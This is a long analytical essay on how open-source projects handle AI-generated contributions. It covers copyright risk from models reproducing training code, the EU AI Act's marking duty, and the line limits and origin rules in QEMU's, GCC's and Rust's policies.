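Whether anyone owns a model's output is a separate question from whether that output infringes someone else's copyright, though discussions of AI policy often merge the two. Code that nobody owns because a model wrote it can still be a copy of code that somebody owns, and a function that a person wrote can infringe too.

For most projects, copied code is a more serious problem than code that nobody owns. Nobody needs permission to submit unowned code, so a lack of copyright does not by itself prevent a truthful sign-off under the DCO, but copying someone's code without permission does. Infringement doesn't require bad intent, so a contributor can infringe by unknowingly submitting someone's code that a model reproduced. She can't safely claim she wrote it independently if the original was in the model's training data.

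Models sometimes reproduce their training code. In 2021 programmers showed that GitHub Copilot would reproduce a famous fast inverse square root routine from the game *Quake III Arena*, comments included. GitHub's own early study of about 450,000 Copilot suggestions found 41 that a researcher classed as recitation, nearly all of them code that already appeared in many places. Weiwei Xu and colleagues reported higher rates in 2025, when they presented LiCoEval, a benchmark they used to test 14 models. Even the best models produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source work in 0.88 to 2.01 percent of cases. Most of the models could not correctly name the licence, and they did worst with copyleft licences.

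These rates are low per suggestion, but they add up for a project that takes thousands of patches. They also come from older models than programmers now use, and from tasks where a model writes a function from a short description. An agent fixing a bug writes code around the project's own names and data structures, which makes a long match less likely. The risk is greatest for well-known algorithms that a programmer asks for by name. The example patch seems fairly safe on this count. Its tests probably resemble thousands of others, but mostly in standard form that nobody can own.

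Courts have said much more about training than about output. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco found that training on books was fair use on the facts before them, and in both cases the output helped the AI company. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote that the plaintiffs would have had a different case if Claude had given users infringing copies, which they did not allege. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's model would not reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even in response to prompts designed to extract the text. So neither ruling protects someone who publishes a model's copy of another person's work.

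In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT would recite the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the recited text were unlawful reproductions, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for them. A week earlier, in Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London had ruled that an image model that stores no copies of its training pictures is not itself an "infringing copy". The Munich ruling is from a court of first instance and concerns song lyrics, which leave much more room for expression than code. It also offers little protection to a contributor who puts the output into a public project, because that is a new act of copying.

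The main lawsuit about code has not tested this point either. In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, alleging that the companies had broken open-source licences and removed copyright notices. They did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim about notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but let a claim over the licences continue. The programmers appealed the requirement that copies be identical. No US court appears to have held a contributor liable for code that a model copied.

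Projects can reduce the risk of accepting copied code without deciding who owns AI output. Copilot has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code on GitHub, and maintainers can search for distinctive lines. Neither method catches a copy with the names changed.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's test concerns deception. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. The duty therefore doesn't fall on contributors who use the system or on projects that accept their patches. Providers that break this rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for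 small firms.

The article exempts AI systems to the extent that they perform "an assistive function for standard editing", or do not "substantially alter" the input or its meaning. On a first reading, this looks like the line software projects want between assisted and generated work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how officials interpret the exemption. They do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over its interpretation.

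The Commission interprets standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Examples include correcting grammar and lightly polishing style. Editing is no longer standard once it changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission uses nearly the same factors to judge whether an alteration is substantial, which it leaves to case-by-case assessment. Summaries require a mark, as does paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning.

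The two tests treat machine translation differently because they have different purposes. The EU AI Act exempts it because a translation gives readers roughly what the author meant and so doesn't deceive them. Under US copyright law, a translator's choice of words is new authorship, so the Copyright Office would probably want an applicant to disclaim the words a machine chose.

The tests also differ on work that mixes human and AI-generated material. The Copyright Office lets the applicant claim copyright in the part she created. The Commission considers such content synthetic, so the provider must still mark what its system generated.

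### Program code falls outside the duty

The Commission excludes all source code from Article 50(2) because a computer is meant to run it, even though its definition of text, as sequences of characters that people can read and interpret, is broad enough to cover code. It also excludes configuration files and comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, so it does not extend to material that people are not meant to "interpret, verify or act upon".

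That reason fits a finished program better than a patch. People review a patch by interpreting and verifying its source code, and maintainers complain that contributors pass off a model's work as their own. Still, the exclusion is explicit, and a provider can rely on it for now.

The exclusion applies less clearly to explanatory prose next to the code. *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, concludes that the exclusion probably covers comments but not separate documentation or explanations. On that view, the agent's code and tests in the example patch need no mark. The description is ordinary text, and a model drafted it from her notes, which is more than correcting grammar, so the company behind the model probably has to mark it.

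In practice the mark might never appear. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives providers a recognised way to comply but leaves the meaning of "standard editing" to the guidelines. Files such as images and PDFs should carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that detection software can recognise. The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, because watermarks are unreliable at that length. Many patch descriptions are shorter than that, and the contributor's own edits could weaken the pattern in a longer one.

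The code of practice is voluntary, but organisations that don't sign it still have to meet the legal duty by other means. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the part for providers.

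Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. An amending law gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that this law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. Both groups now have to comply, but nobody has to mark output from before August.

A software project could still use the Commission's wording in its own policy, but it would have to decide what the words mean for code. Fixing indentation would surely count as standard editing, and writing a function from a bug report would not. Refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, is harder to classify because it keeps the meaning but deliberately changes the style. The agent's work on the example patch would fail the test because the agent wrote new code from a description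 of a fault, while a tool that only tidied her 25 lines afterwards would pass.

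## QEMU and GCC: limits of 20 and 15 lines

A project can accept small amounts of AI-generated code instead of banning it or accepting it freely. A short copied passage does less legal damage than a long one, and a reviewer can read it in a few minutes. QEMU, which imitates one kind of computer on another and also runs virtual machines, has had a proposed limit of 20 lines since May 2026, but its published rule is apparently still a ban. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), which translates C and several other languages into processor instructions, has an AI policy that relies on an older GNU figure of about 15 lines, though the policy itself never mentions that number.

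### QEMU's ban of June 2025

The text of QEMU's ban and most of the reasoning for it come from *docs*, Daniel Berrangé's patch to the project's developer documentation. He starts from the DCO, which everyone who sends QEMU a patch must sign. For code that a model wrote, the signer would have to rely on the clause about earlier work or the one about work received from someone else, and Berrangé did not think anyone could credibly claim either. A model's training material usually includes a lot of code under restrictive terms, and even purely open-source material would include code whose licences conflict with QEMU's. The companies that sell the tools assure users that there is no problem, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

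QEMU therefore declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The argument leaves out the DCO's first clause, which covers work that the signer created "in whole or in part". The author of the example patch could cite that clause, since she wrote 25 of the 40 lines of program code. But this wouldn't help her much, because the clause also requires the right to submit the whole contribution, and Berrangé doubts her right to submit the other 15 lines.

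QEMU's ban does not cover research, debugging or static analysis (automatic checking of code without running it), as long as the model's output stays out of the patch. Paolo Bonzini, a long-standing QEMU maintainer who wrote most of the later proposals, clarified afterward in *docs/code-provenance* that the policy is about generated content, not the tools that generate it.

Other developers challenged two parts of the ban almost immediately. QEMU refuses patches where AI use is "either known or suspected", and Michael Tsirkin, another maintainer, asked who would do the suspecting and whether this was draconian. Berrangé replied that he meant patches with obvious signs of careless AI output, such as invented functions, whose authors had not declared any AI use. Tsirkin also wanted room for refactoring. Changing a function's definition may require the same small adjustment to hundreds of lines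 that call it, and in his view only the first change is expressive. Kevin Wolf pointed out that conventional tools could make such changes long before language models existed. Stefan Hajnoczi answered that describing the change in plain English is easier than writing the search patterns those tools need. He suggested, as a rule of thumb, that contributors avoid using AI for anything they think copyright would protect.

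Berrangé had presented the ban as temporary. It was best, he wrote, to "start strict and safe, then relax".

### Changes with only one sensible form

By September 2025, QEMU had an informal process for exceptions. A contributor would describe what she wanted to use AI for, and the project would try to agree on why someone could credibly sign the DCO in that case. Bonzini said an exception would only record that the project was comfortable with an argument a reasonable contributor might make, and would not "solve the AI copyright problem".

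The first exception that Bonzini (2025) proposed in *docs/code-provenance* was for changes with "limited creative content". These are mechanical transformations with "reasonably only one way" to implement them, so any tool, or a person with a text editor, would produce substantially the same lines. He argued that if a contributor could have made the same change by hand, her choice of tool shouldn't affect whether she can sign. The reasoning resembles the courts' refusal to grant copyright protection to code whose expression is inseparable from its idea. Such changes are also fairly easy to test, and contributors can keep them in separate commits. Bonzini encouraged people to include their prompts, and asked maintainers to get a second opinion and not to use the exception for their own patches.

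The example patch would not have qualified, because a bug usually has more than one reasonable fix.

Peter Maydell, another senior maintainer, was unenthusiastic but stressed that he was not trying to veto the idea. As he saw it, the existing policy was that the legal risks were unclear and the project would not accept them. Anyone could follow that without making a difficult judgement about which changes are safe. With exceptions, the project would have to make those judgements or push them onto contributors and reviewers. He preferred to allow no exceptions until the law became clearer.

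Bonzini agreed in principle but thought that the simplicity was partly an illusion. The ban depends on honour, because skilled users can easily hide AI use. In his words, "it only tells you who is to blame" when AI code gets in. Mechanical changes are harder still to police, since nobody can tell from the result whether a person, a script or a model made them. People who face a flat ban and almost no risk of discovery will tend to use the tool anyway and keep quiet. If the project allowed some uses, a few of these people might be honest about it, and Bonzini expected fewer hidden violations overall, even of the kinds that were still banned.

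He offered no evidence for that prediction, and a project could hardly collect any, because it doesn't see hidden violations. Still, he partly answers Maydell's argument, because even a simple rule is hard to apply if the reviewer can't find out the facts. Bonzini said he would accept having no exception if that was the consensus, and a year later the policy still listed none.

### The 20-line proposal

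On 28 May 2026 Bonzini posted a much broader revision, and a second version a day later. The 20-line figure comes from this revision, which would replace the ban in *docs/devel* with a list of permitted uses (Bonzini, 2026).

| Kind of change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Mechanical changes | Preferably made with a conventional tool; AI may help if the contributor doesn't know how |
| Small bug fixes | 20 lines of code or fewer, not counting tests; the contributor must understand and explain them |
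| Documentation and comments | Substantial human oversight, with every technical detail checked |
| Tests | The contributor confirms that each test checks the intended behaviour |
| Large amounts of AI-generated changes, or anything else | The contributor asks the maintainer first, who may treat it as an experiment and has no duty to accept it |

Bonzini's reasons in 2026 differed from those he gave in 2025, when he asked what kind of code could raise a copyright problem at all. He now noted that the DCO concerns the legal right to contribute, not "creative expression", and asked how much trouble a copyright problem would cause if it came to light later. The law on copying by models was still unsettled, but projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and companies such as Red Hat, the Linux vendor that employs several QEMU developers, had judged the risk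 acceptable. QEMU's position is weaker than Red Hat's because it is a community of individuals with no legal department, and even a baseless claim would distract the project for a long time.

Red Hat concedes that a model may occasionally replicate someone's code. Bonzini did not think careful oversight was a practical defence against this, which seems right, because a contributor can understand every line of a function without knowing that it came from another project. He therefore proposed allowing AI only where a copyright violation would be easy to revert and unlikely to spread. A project can quickly delete a test or rewrite a small fix, but core code becomes hard to remove once other code depends on it.

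Easy removal limits the harm from a mistake but does not undo it. The copied lines would remain in QEMU's past releases and Git history, and other projects may have already borrowed them. Deleting the code stops QEMU from copying it further and gives a copyright owner who complains most of what they are likely to want. This is a good practical response to the legal risk, though it would not count as legal compliance.

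Bonzini also cited the burden on reviewers. AI reduces the work of writing a patch but not of reviewing it, and it may even make review harder, because a reviewer can no longer assume that the author has thought through every line. He presented the limits as serving both purposes, and for short bug fixes they do. They protect reviewers less reliably for tests and documentation, where the proposal sets no line count and only asks contributors to contact the maintainer before sending "large amounts" of AI-generated changes. Contributors have to judge what counts as large.

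Nobody who replied to either version disputed the figure of 20, and Bonzini did not explain it.

### What the label would record

Under the proposal, contributors would add an "AI-used-for:" trailer to any patch that a model had produced or "substantively" shaped. The trailer would list one or more of the words "code", "tests", "docs" and "research", with an optional short note in brackets, such as "refactoring" or "prototype". Contributors wouldn't need to name the model. The proposal explicitly rules out the "Assisted-by:" trailer, which many projects use, as well as "Co-authored-by:" and "Generated-by:".

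Bonzini wanted the trailer to tell reviewers what the AI did, because that affects how they read the patch much more than the name of a product does. In the first version, he added that an unusual trailer also helps check whether the author has read the policy. If a contributor's agent added "Co-authored-by:" by default, that would show that neither of them had read it. The drawback is that people who contribute to several projects have to remember a different label for each.

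Including prompts would be optional. The proposal's examples of helpful prompts contain concrete instructions, such as moving a named field from one data structure to another and using an existing variable where there is one. "Write testcases for the new functions" is unhelpful because it doesn't show a reviewer how the contributor guided the tool.

The trailer is not meant for "background" uses such as autocompletion, or for asking a model to look over a patch before sending it. This spares people from labelling nearly everything they write, but the exemption applies only to the label. The limits on size and type still cover any model output that ends up in a contribution, including accepted completions. Read strictly, the policy means that someone who wrote a 60-line function with autocompletion switched on would have broken the limit but would have no duty to mention it. Bonzini can hardly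 have intended that, and a maintainer would probably ignore it, but a sentence excluding autocompletion from the limits as well would settle the matter.

The developers also disagreed about commit messages. Alex Bennée, who leads virtualisation work at the engineering company Linaro, wanted to tell contributors not to use AI for them, because summarising a change and giving the reasons for it shows that the author understands it. Zoltan Balaton had made a similar suggestion because it might force people to read their own patches, though he admitted that they could ignore the rule. Bonzini agreed that writing the bulk of the message should be "a conscious act of the submitter", but he left out the prohibition because he didn't want people to think they could not even ask for copy-editing. In the example patch, a model drafted the description from the author's notes. Bennée's proposal would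 forbid this, while Bonzini's text would leave it to the reviewers, who could still ask her to explain the change in her own words.

### Maydell's objections

Maydell accepted most of the new reasoning but thought it conflicted with the rule that a contributor may ask the maintainer responsible for the relevant part of QEMU to allow a change that exceeds the limits. If the limits exist to spare maintainers work, it makes sense to let a maintainer volunteer for more. But if they exist to limit the "blast-radius" of a copyright problem, the whole project bears the risk, and a single maintainer should not be able to accept it for everyone.

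Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code to be so specific to QEMU that the chance of accidental copying was nil. Bonzini gave two examples. QEMU developers often write code against a part of the Linux kernel that is still under review, and have to adjust it when the kernel side changes. These adjustments aren't quite mechanical, but a person has already determined the design. The other example was boilerplate code in Rust, where a contributor might write the full specification and let a model fill in a skeleton. He would "absolutely not reject" that, and he wanted to favour this sort of quick generation over handing a whole implementation to an agent.

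These cases are sensible, but they don't fully answer the objection. Both replies concern how likely a model is to have copied something, while Bonzini based his limits on the other part of the risk, how hard the code would be to remove afterwards. A maintainer's confidence that code is original does not make it easier to remove. A consistent policy might let maintainers waive the limit only for code that could not plausibly exist elsewhere, or require a second maintainer to agree, as Bonzini suggested in 2025.

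Under this arrangement, contributors may also have nobody to ask for permission to work on about a third of QEMU's code. According to Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, only about two-thirds of the code has maintainers who can actively review and accept patches. Nobody raised this problem in the discussion.

Maydell also objected to AI-written documentation and comments. Compiling and testing provide at least some automatic checks on generated code, but only "human eyeballs" can check documentation. More importantly, comments and documentation should record what the programmers intended. If a model writes them from the code, they can only restate what the code does, errors included, so nobody can use them later to discover that the code is wrong.

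Tsirkin answered that AI greatly helps people who are not native speakers of English. Maydell accepted that use. He was content for people to write the text and have a model correct the grammar, or to write in their own language and have it translated, but he did not much like the idea of a model drafting the text from nothing. Bonzini agreed with both points. He was not enthusiastic about AI-written documentation either, and had harshly reviewed another developer's unedited experiment. He still kept the category because he saw some promising uses, such as short comments on every Rust function where a person had already written a summary of the whole file.

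Maydell's distinction could have gone into the policy almost word for word, as an origin test for documentation only. The test would have allowed a model to polish or translate a person's text, but not to write the first draft.

### The ban still stands

Tsirkin and Philippe Mathieu-Daudé quickly endorsed the proposal, as did Bennée, provided that Bonzini made a few changes. But it does not appear to have been merged. The copy of the policy in QEMU's *Code provenance* still contained the ban in July 2026. So did the published documentation in August, which listed no exceptions under the heading for them.

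QEMU's practice may be becoming more permissive than its published policy. In September Bennée described the effect of AI on the project's bug tracker. The number of reports began to climb faster around March, and one person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. He asked people who use AI to find bugs to be open about it, to cut the wordy parts of their reports, and to "go a step further and propose a patch", since a patch often explains a problem better than pages of text. He added that if the patch turns into a huge redesign, the model may have misunderstood how QEMU works. That remark makes sense only if he expects a model to have helped with the patch, and under the published policy QEMU would decline such a patch. His request fits the 20-line proposal much better, because he wanted these reporters to send short fixes with tests.

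### GCC and "legally significant" changes

GCC took up the subject later, when its steering committee approved a group on 24 April 2026 to draft a policy, according to a GCC working page (GCC, 2026). Jonathan Wakely was named lead, and the group had up to three months for a first assessment. Contributors had begun to send work written wholly or partly by language models, and they wanted to know whether this was allowed. The group meant to treat the justification for the policy as being as important as the policy itself, but the policy that followed that summer includes no reasons for its rules.

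Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines "any legally significant contributions" that include or are derived from AI-generated content. Maintainers may accept legally insignificant AI-generated contributions if contributors mark them clearly. They may also accept test cases of any size that a model generated "in whole or in part". The commit message for anything containing AI-generated content must carry an "Assisted-by:" tag, which Bonzini's proposal rules out for QEMU. The submitter must be a person who understands the change and is ready to answer questions about it. Only a person may sign off on the change under the DCO or decide to include it.

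GCC's policy allows personal use. Contributors may rely on screen readers, translation, and help with spelling or grammar if they check the result. They may also use AI for research, debugging, finding bugs and supporting their own review of a patch, as long as its output doesn't go into the contribution. The policy exempts code that GCC imports from other projects, which avoids the difficulty that NetBSD's guidelines create for imports. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

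The policy doesn't define "legally significant". The term comes from *Information for Maintainers of GNU Software*, the handbook of the GNU Project, to which GCC belongs. For many GNU programs, the Free Software Foundation asks contributors to sign papers that transfer their copyright to it, so that it can enforce the licence in court. Under the handbook, contributors don't need to sign for changes too small for copyright to matter, meaning fewer than about 15 lines. GCC has not required these papers since 2021 and accepts a sign-off under the DCO instead, but its policy still uses the term.

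The handbook qualifies the number in two ways. A regular series of identical changes, such as renaming something throughout a program, is not legally significant however many lines it touches. However, small changes by one person can add up to a significant contribution, because the handbook counts that person's total regardless of when they sent each part.

The first qualification applies easily to AI-generated code, and it has much the same effect as QEMU's category of mechanical changes. The rule about adding up is harder to apply, because it totals one person's changes, and it is unclear whether AI-generated lines count toward the contributor's total or the model's. If they count toward the contributor's, she can submit only about 15 lines of AI-generated code in her lifetime, and the example patch alone might use up the allowance. If they count toward the model's, a popular model passed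 15 lines long ago. Maintainers could instead judge each patch separately and drop the rule, which is probably what they will do.

The purpose of the original rule suggests that maintainers would do better to add up the parts of a single piece of work, and that they can ignore the contributor's history. The handbook adds up one person's changes because she owns all of them, so ten small patches could give her a real claim over part of the program. Lines from a model have no such common owner. If a model copied eight lines from one project in March and eight from another in June, GCC would have two trivial copies from two unrelated owners, and adding them together would be meaningless. The total matters when the pieces come from the same place, as when someone splits a 60-line function into four patches.

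### Do 40 lines count, or 15?

QEMU's current ban excludes the entire example patch, including its tests. The table below applies the 20-line proposal and GCC's policy to the 40 lines of program code. Both have a separate exemption that covers the 120 lines of tests.

| What the maintainer counts | Lines | QEMU's proposed limit of 20 | GCC's threshold of about 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's lines that survive unchanged | 15 | Within it | On the threshold |
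| Those lines and her rewritten versions of the rest | 40 | Over it | Over it |

Under QEMU's proposal, small bug fixes should "be limited to 20 lines of code or less". The natural reading is that the limit applies to the whole fix, which is over it at 40 lines. A more generous reader could argue that the limit covers only AI-generated lines, because QEMU has no objection to a person writing 40 lines herself. That reader has a point if the concern is copied code, since only 15 lines, or perhaps a few more with autocompletion, could be a verbatim copy. If the concern is the reviewer's time, all 40 lines count because the reviewer has to read them all.

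The stricter reading has a practical advantage because nobody can check a limit on AI-generated lines. Anyone can count the lines in a fix, but only the author knows which ones came from the agent, and after an afternoon of rewriting even she may not be sure.

GCC's wording leaves less doubt, because it covers contributions "derived from" AI-generated content. She started from the agent's 40 lines and changed 25 of them, so the whole fix derives from the agent's output, including the lines she rewrote, and is well over the 15-line limit. Without that phrase, only the 15 lines she left unchanged would count, which is exactly the limit. The handbook's figure is approximate, so the maintainer would have to decide. GCC also has no exemption for autocompletion, so a few autocompleted lines among the 25 would push the total past 15.

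It is uncertain how far back in a patch's history "derived" reaches. In copyright law, a derivative work adapts an earlier work that somebody owns. If nobody owns the agent's version, her rewriting infringes nothing, and the word would have no legal effect. It would matter if the agent had copied a stranger's code, since changing 25 of 40 lines might not be enough to avoid infringing the original. GCC's maintainers seem to want to guard against that possibility without having to investigate it, and reading "derived" in its ordinary sense does so.

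The author has better options under both texts than under a complete ban. If QEMU's proposal took effect, she could ask the maintainer in advance or find a fix of 20 lines or fewer. For GCC, she could send the agent's tests with an "Assisted-by:" tag and write the program code again herself, using what she learned about the bug, since the policy allows AI for analysis. If she kept the agent's version open in another window while writing, it would be unclear whether her code counted as derived from it. An AI-drafted commit description would also need GCC's tag, because the description is part of the commit and the policy's allowance for help with spelling and grammar doesn't cover drafting.

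### More room for tests

Both projects treat tests more leniently than program code, and QEMU's proposal extends this leniency to documentation and comments. These limits depend on the type of file, which maintainers can see at a glance because tests and documentation normally have their own folders.

Bonzini's reason, that such code is easy to remove, applies well to tests. A GCC test case is typically a small program that the compiler should translate correctly or reject, and nothing else in GCC relies on it. If someone complained about one, the project could delete it and lose only that check. GCC may well exempt tests for the same reason, though its policy doesn't explain the exemption. The exemption also permits more use of models where they are most useful, since many programmers find tests tedious to write.

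Mistakes in tests, however, can be harder to notice than mistakes in program code. A model that reads faulty code may write a test that expects the faulty result, so the test passes now and would fail if someone fixed the bug. Other tests pass whatever the program does. QEMU's proposal would require the contributor to confirm that a regression test, which guards against the return of an old bug, fails without the fix and "passes for the right reason". The author of the example patch understands her 120 lines of tests, but she would also have to run them against the old version of the program and watch them fail. GCC's policy has no equivalent requirement, so its reviewers must rely on their usual standards.

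Exempting some contributions from the limits also shifts effort towards them. An agent can produce 120 lines of tests as easily as 20, and reviewers have to read them and then maintain them for years. GCC's policy sets no limit on tests, and QEMU's proposal only asks contributors to contact the maintainer before sending a large amount. If reviewing time is scarce, a maintainer could reasonably ask for the three tests that matter and decline the rest.

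### Splitting a change and counting dense lines

Contributors could try to get around a 20-line limit by splitting a change into several patches. This would work badly for the example patch, because reviewers expect each patch to be complete and to leave the program in working order, and half a bug fix rarely does. Splitting works much better for larger jobs. Someone adding a feature made of ten short functions can send them one at a time and describe each as a small correction. QEMU's proposal has no explicit rule about counting related patches together. Its main protection is that only bug fixes qualify, which rules out a new feature even if it is sent in parts, but a maintainer has to notice the pattern.

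GNU's rule about totals closes that gap, but unlike a per-patch limit, it requires someone to keep track of what each contributor has already sent and which parts a model wrote. Maintainers can search the project's history for "Assisted-by:" and the contributor's name, but this only finds patches where the contributor used the tag.

A limit on the size of each patch also doesn't limit the number of patches. Fifty fixes of 20 lines are 1,000 lines to review, with fifty explanations to read, and agents can produce such small fixes with very little effort. Bennée's reporter with the 120 issues could presumably have attached a short patch to each. The proposal's request to ask before sending "large amounts" of AI-generated changes might cover fifty patches from one person, but it gives no figure, so QEMU might soon need a limit on patches per person.

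Lines are also a poor measure of content. In C, QEMU's main language, a line may hold a single closing brace or a dense calculation that took someone a week. The routine from *Quake III Arena* that programmers got Copilot to reproduce is one of the most recognisable pieces of code, yet it does its work in about a dozen lines and would fit within either limit. In *Oracle v. Google*, a US lawsuit over the Android operating system, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed copyright by copying a simple nine-line function called rangeCheck, and an appeals court declined to treat the copying as too small to matter. The parties had agreed on zero damages for it, which suggests that such a copy is worth little, but the case shows that no number of lines makes copying lawful in itself.

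Conversely, 60 lines that list a device's numerical codes may contain nothing anyone could own or a reviewer would need to think about. The mechanical category and GNU's exemption for repeated changes cover some of these cases. A project could refine the count by leaving out blank lines, braces and comments, but each refinement gives newcomers one more thing to learn, and people can rearrange code to suit any formula. A programmer who needs to lose three lines can usually join a few together, which only makes the code harder to read.

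### What a number buys

Despite these faults, people can apply a numerical limit before they act, an advantage Kaplow describes. A contributor who sees that a fix will take 80 lines knows that she should write it herself or ask first. An agent can also apply the limit if someone tells it to read the policy, because counting lines doesn't require judging what the maintainers will think.

A line limit also lets a maintainer reject a patch without accusing anyone, by saying "This is 40 lines and the limit is 20." Telling a stranger that her use of AI was too substantial invites her to disagree, and Berrangé's exchange with Tsirkin about "suspected" use shows how quickly such language sounds like an accusation. Avoiding these disputes may be the most valuable thing about a limit for volunteers who answer several such people a week.

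The limit also caps the damage. If a 20-line fix turns out to contain copied code, somebody has to rewrite at most 20 lines. A limit of 15 or 25 lines would work about as well. This benefit depends on honest labels, so that the project can find the lines, and on maintainers not waiving the limit too often, which was Maydell's worry.

GCC's limit has less of this effect than QEMU's would, because it is approximate and stands in for a legal idea. In Schauer's terms, it is closer to a rule of thumb. A maintainer can look past the line count and ask whether copyright would matter for these particular lines, so she can refuse a dozen famous lines and accept 60 routine ones. But a contributor with 17 lines can't be sure how they will be treated until someone decides.

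## Rust: asking who wrote the first version

GCC's rule covers code "derived from" AI output, but the phrase mainly helps maintainers decide which lines to count. In the main repository of the Rust programming language, the rules depend almost entirely on a text's origin. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* restricts whatever an LLM "originally created", and no amount of later editing lifts the restriction. Jynn Nelson, who wrote the original draft, announced the policy on 5 August 2026 in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026), and it appears to still be in force.

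The repository, rust-lang/rust, holds the compiler and the standard library, so every Rust program depends on it. The teams responsible for the compiler, the standard library, the type system, the documentation tool and the build system ratified the policy. The language team did not, so its proposals and reports are exempt even when they are in the same repository. Rust's other repositories can have their own rules, and the policy doesn't cover outside packages that the compiler uses.

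### Why the teams wanted a rule

A polished, well-tested patch used to mean that its author had put in time, understood the change, and might well keep contributing. Rust's reviewers relied on that. They were reluctant to close a stranger's patch and treated it as a sign that the person wanted mentoring. Nelson thinks LLMs have made all of these signals unreliable. In the Rust Project's collection of members' opinions, which predates the policy, a contributor called lcnr complained that LLMs break "nearly all of our current ways to detect effort", so reviewers spend their time on the wrong people.

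The repository had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote the announcement. Rust has long had more people who want to write code than people willing to review it. Most of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea and what form it should take, and more code doesn't help with that. Some contributors were also pasting reviewers' questions into a chatbot and pasting back the answers. Moderators handled these problems using unpublished notes, so newcomers had patches closed for reasons they could not look up.

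Copyright played little part in Rust's policy. According to a draft proposal in Rust RFCs (2026), a collection of formal proposals for the language and project, the Rust Foundation's lawyers had no significant concerns about accepting LLM-generated code. Rust's licences are also permissive, like NetBSD's, so it matters little to the project if no one owns the copyright in some of its code. Rust's origin test therefore needs a different justification from QEMU's ban.

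Nelson, who posts on GitHub as jyn514, opened the draft for comment in April as *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026). DeVault (2026), in a post with the same title, reproduces the list of subjects that commenters could not discuss: the environmental impact of LLMs, their long-term social or economic impact, the copyright status of their output, and moral judgements about people who use them. Gentoo had put several of these concerns into its policy. Rust's members disagree about them too deeply to settle anything, and the project operates by consensus, with no leader who could ban LLMs or allow them freely. Even with those subjects excluded, Nelson describes needing some 30 people's approval as a "nightmare".

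### What contributors may do

By the policy's own summary, LLMs are fine for answering questions and for analysing, refining, checking or reviewing work, but not for creating it.

| Treatment | Uses |
|---|---|
| Allowed without disclosure | Anything that only the user sees, such as questions about the code, private reviews and personal tools; clearly experimental patches that nobody has to review |
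| Allowed with disclosure | Trivial changes; machine translation; finding bugs that the person then verifies; review bots that a maintainer has approved; LLM-created code that meets the conditions of an experiment |
| Banned | LLM-created comments, bug reports and patch descriptions; LLM-created documentation, error messages and warnings; letting an LLM's review decide whether to merge or reject a patch; requiring anyone to use an LLM |

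The bans on LLM-created comments and descriptions exempt text that the poster clearly quotes and marks, as long as the rest of the comment makes sense without it. The aim is that nobody except the author has to read LLM-written text unless they choose to.

### "Originally created by an LLM"

The phrase means text that an LLM generated, "and then possibly edited by a human". The policy adds that "no amount of editing can change how it was originally created", because how a text is first written sets its style, which is very hard to change afterwards. It refers readers to a much older essay about copyright for background.

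*What Colour are your bits?* (mskala, 2004) uses "Colour" for facts about where data came from, which nobody can discover by examining the data. A friend of mskala's recorded *4'33"*, John Cage's silent composition, by having a software synthesizer play another piece at zero volume. The file was identical, bit for bit, to one made by compressing plain zeroes, but the friend maintained, as a joke, that only his was a performance of Cage's work. Plagiarism also depends on where the words came from. If two people publish the same four-word sentence, and one thought of it while the other copied it, only the second has to use quotation marks.

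Programmers learn to treat identical files as the same thing, while lawyers routinely ask where a file came from. mskala thinks both sides have good reasons, and that trouble starts when programmers promise to detect Colour by inspecting data or labelling it. A label is only more data, and anyone can remove it.

The essay supports Rust's literal claim that if a model wrote the first version, later edits can't change that, but this is close to a truism. It is less helpful in explaining why that should matter. In copyright law, the origin of a copy matters because it determines whether someone has permission. Rust's stated reason is style, which is a property of the finished text. If a contributor edited out all of the model's style, the restriction would still apply even though the reason for it was gone. In Schauer's terms, the rule is over-inclusive in that case. The teams offer no evidence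 that style is so hard to change. Its persistence seems likely enough in a long document, where an editor usually keeps the order and emphasis, but less so in 25 lines of code that somebody has rewritten.

Another of mskala's examples gives Rust a better argument. Whether a file contains a virus depends only on its contents, but the owner of an infected computer can't trust the tools she would use to check, so she replaces every file that might be infected, including many clean ones. "Might be infected" is a Colour, and she uses it because testing for the virus itself is too hard. Rust's reviewers similarly ask where code came from because they can't easily find out whether somebody has thought it through. This is a sound reason to be more careful with code from a model, but the reviewers are using origin as a substitute for understanding, so a contributor who can show that she understands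 her patch has grounds to complain about the extra conditions.

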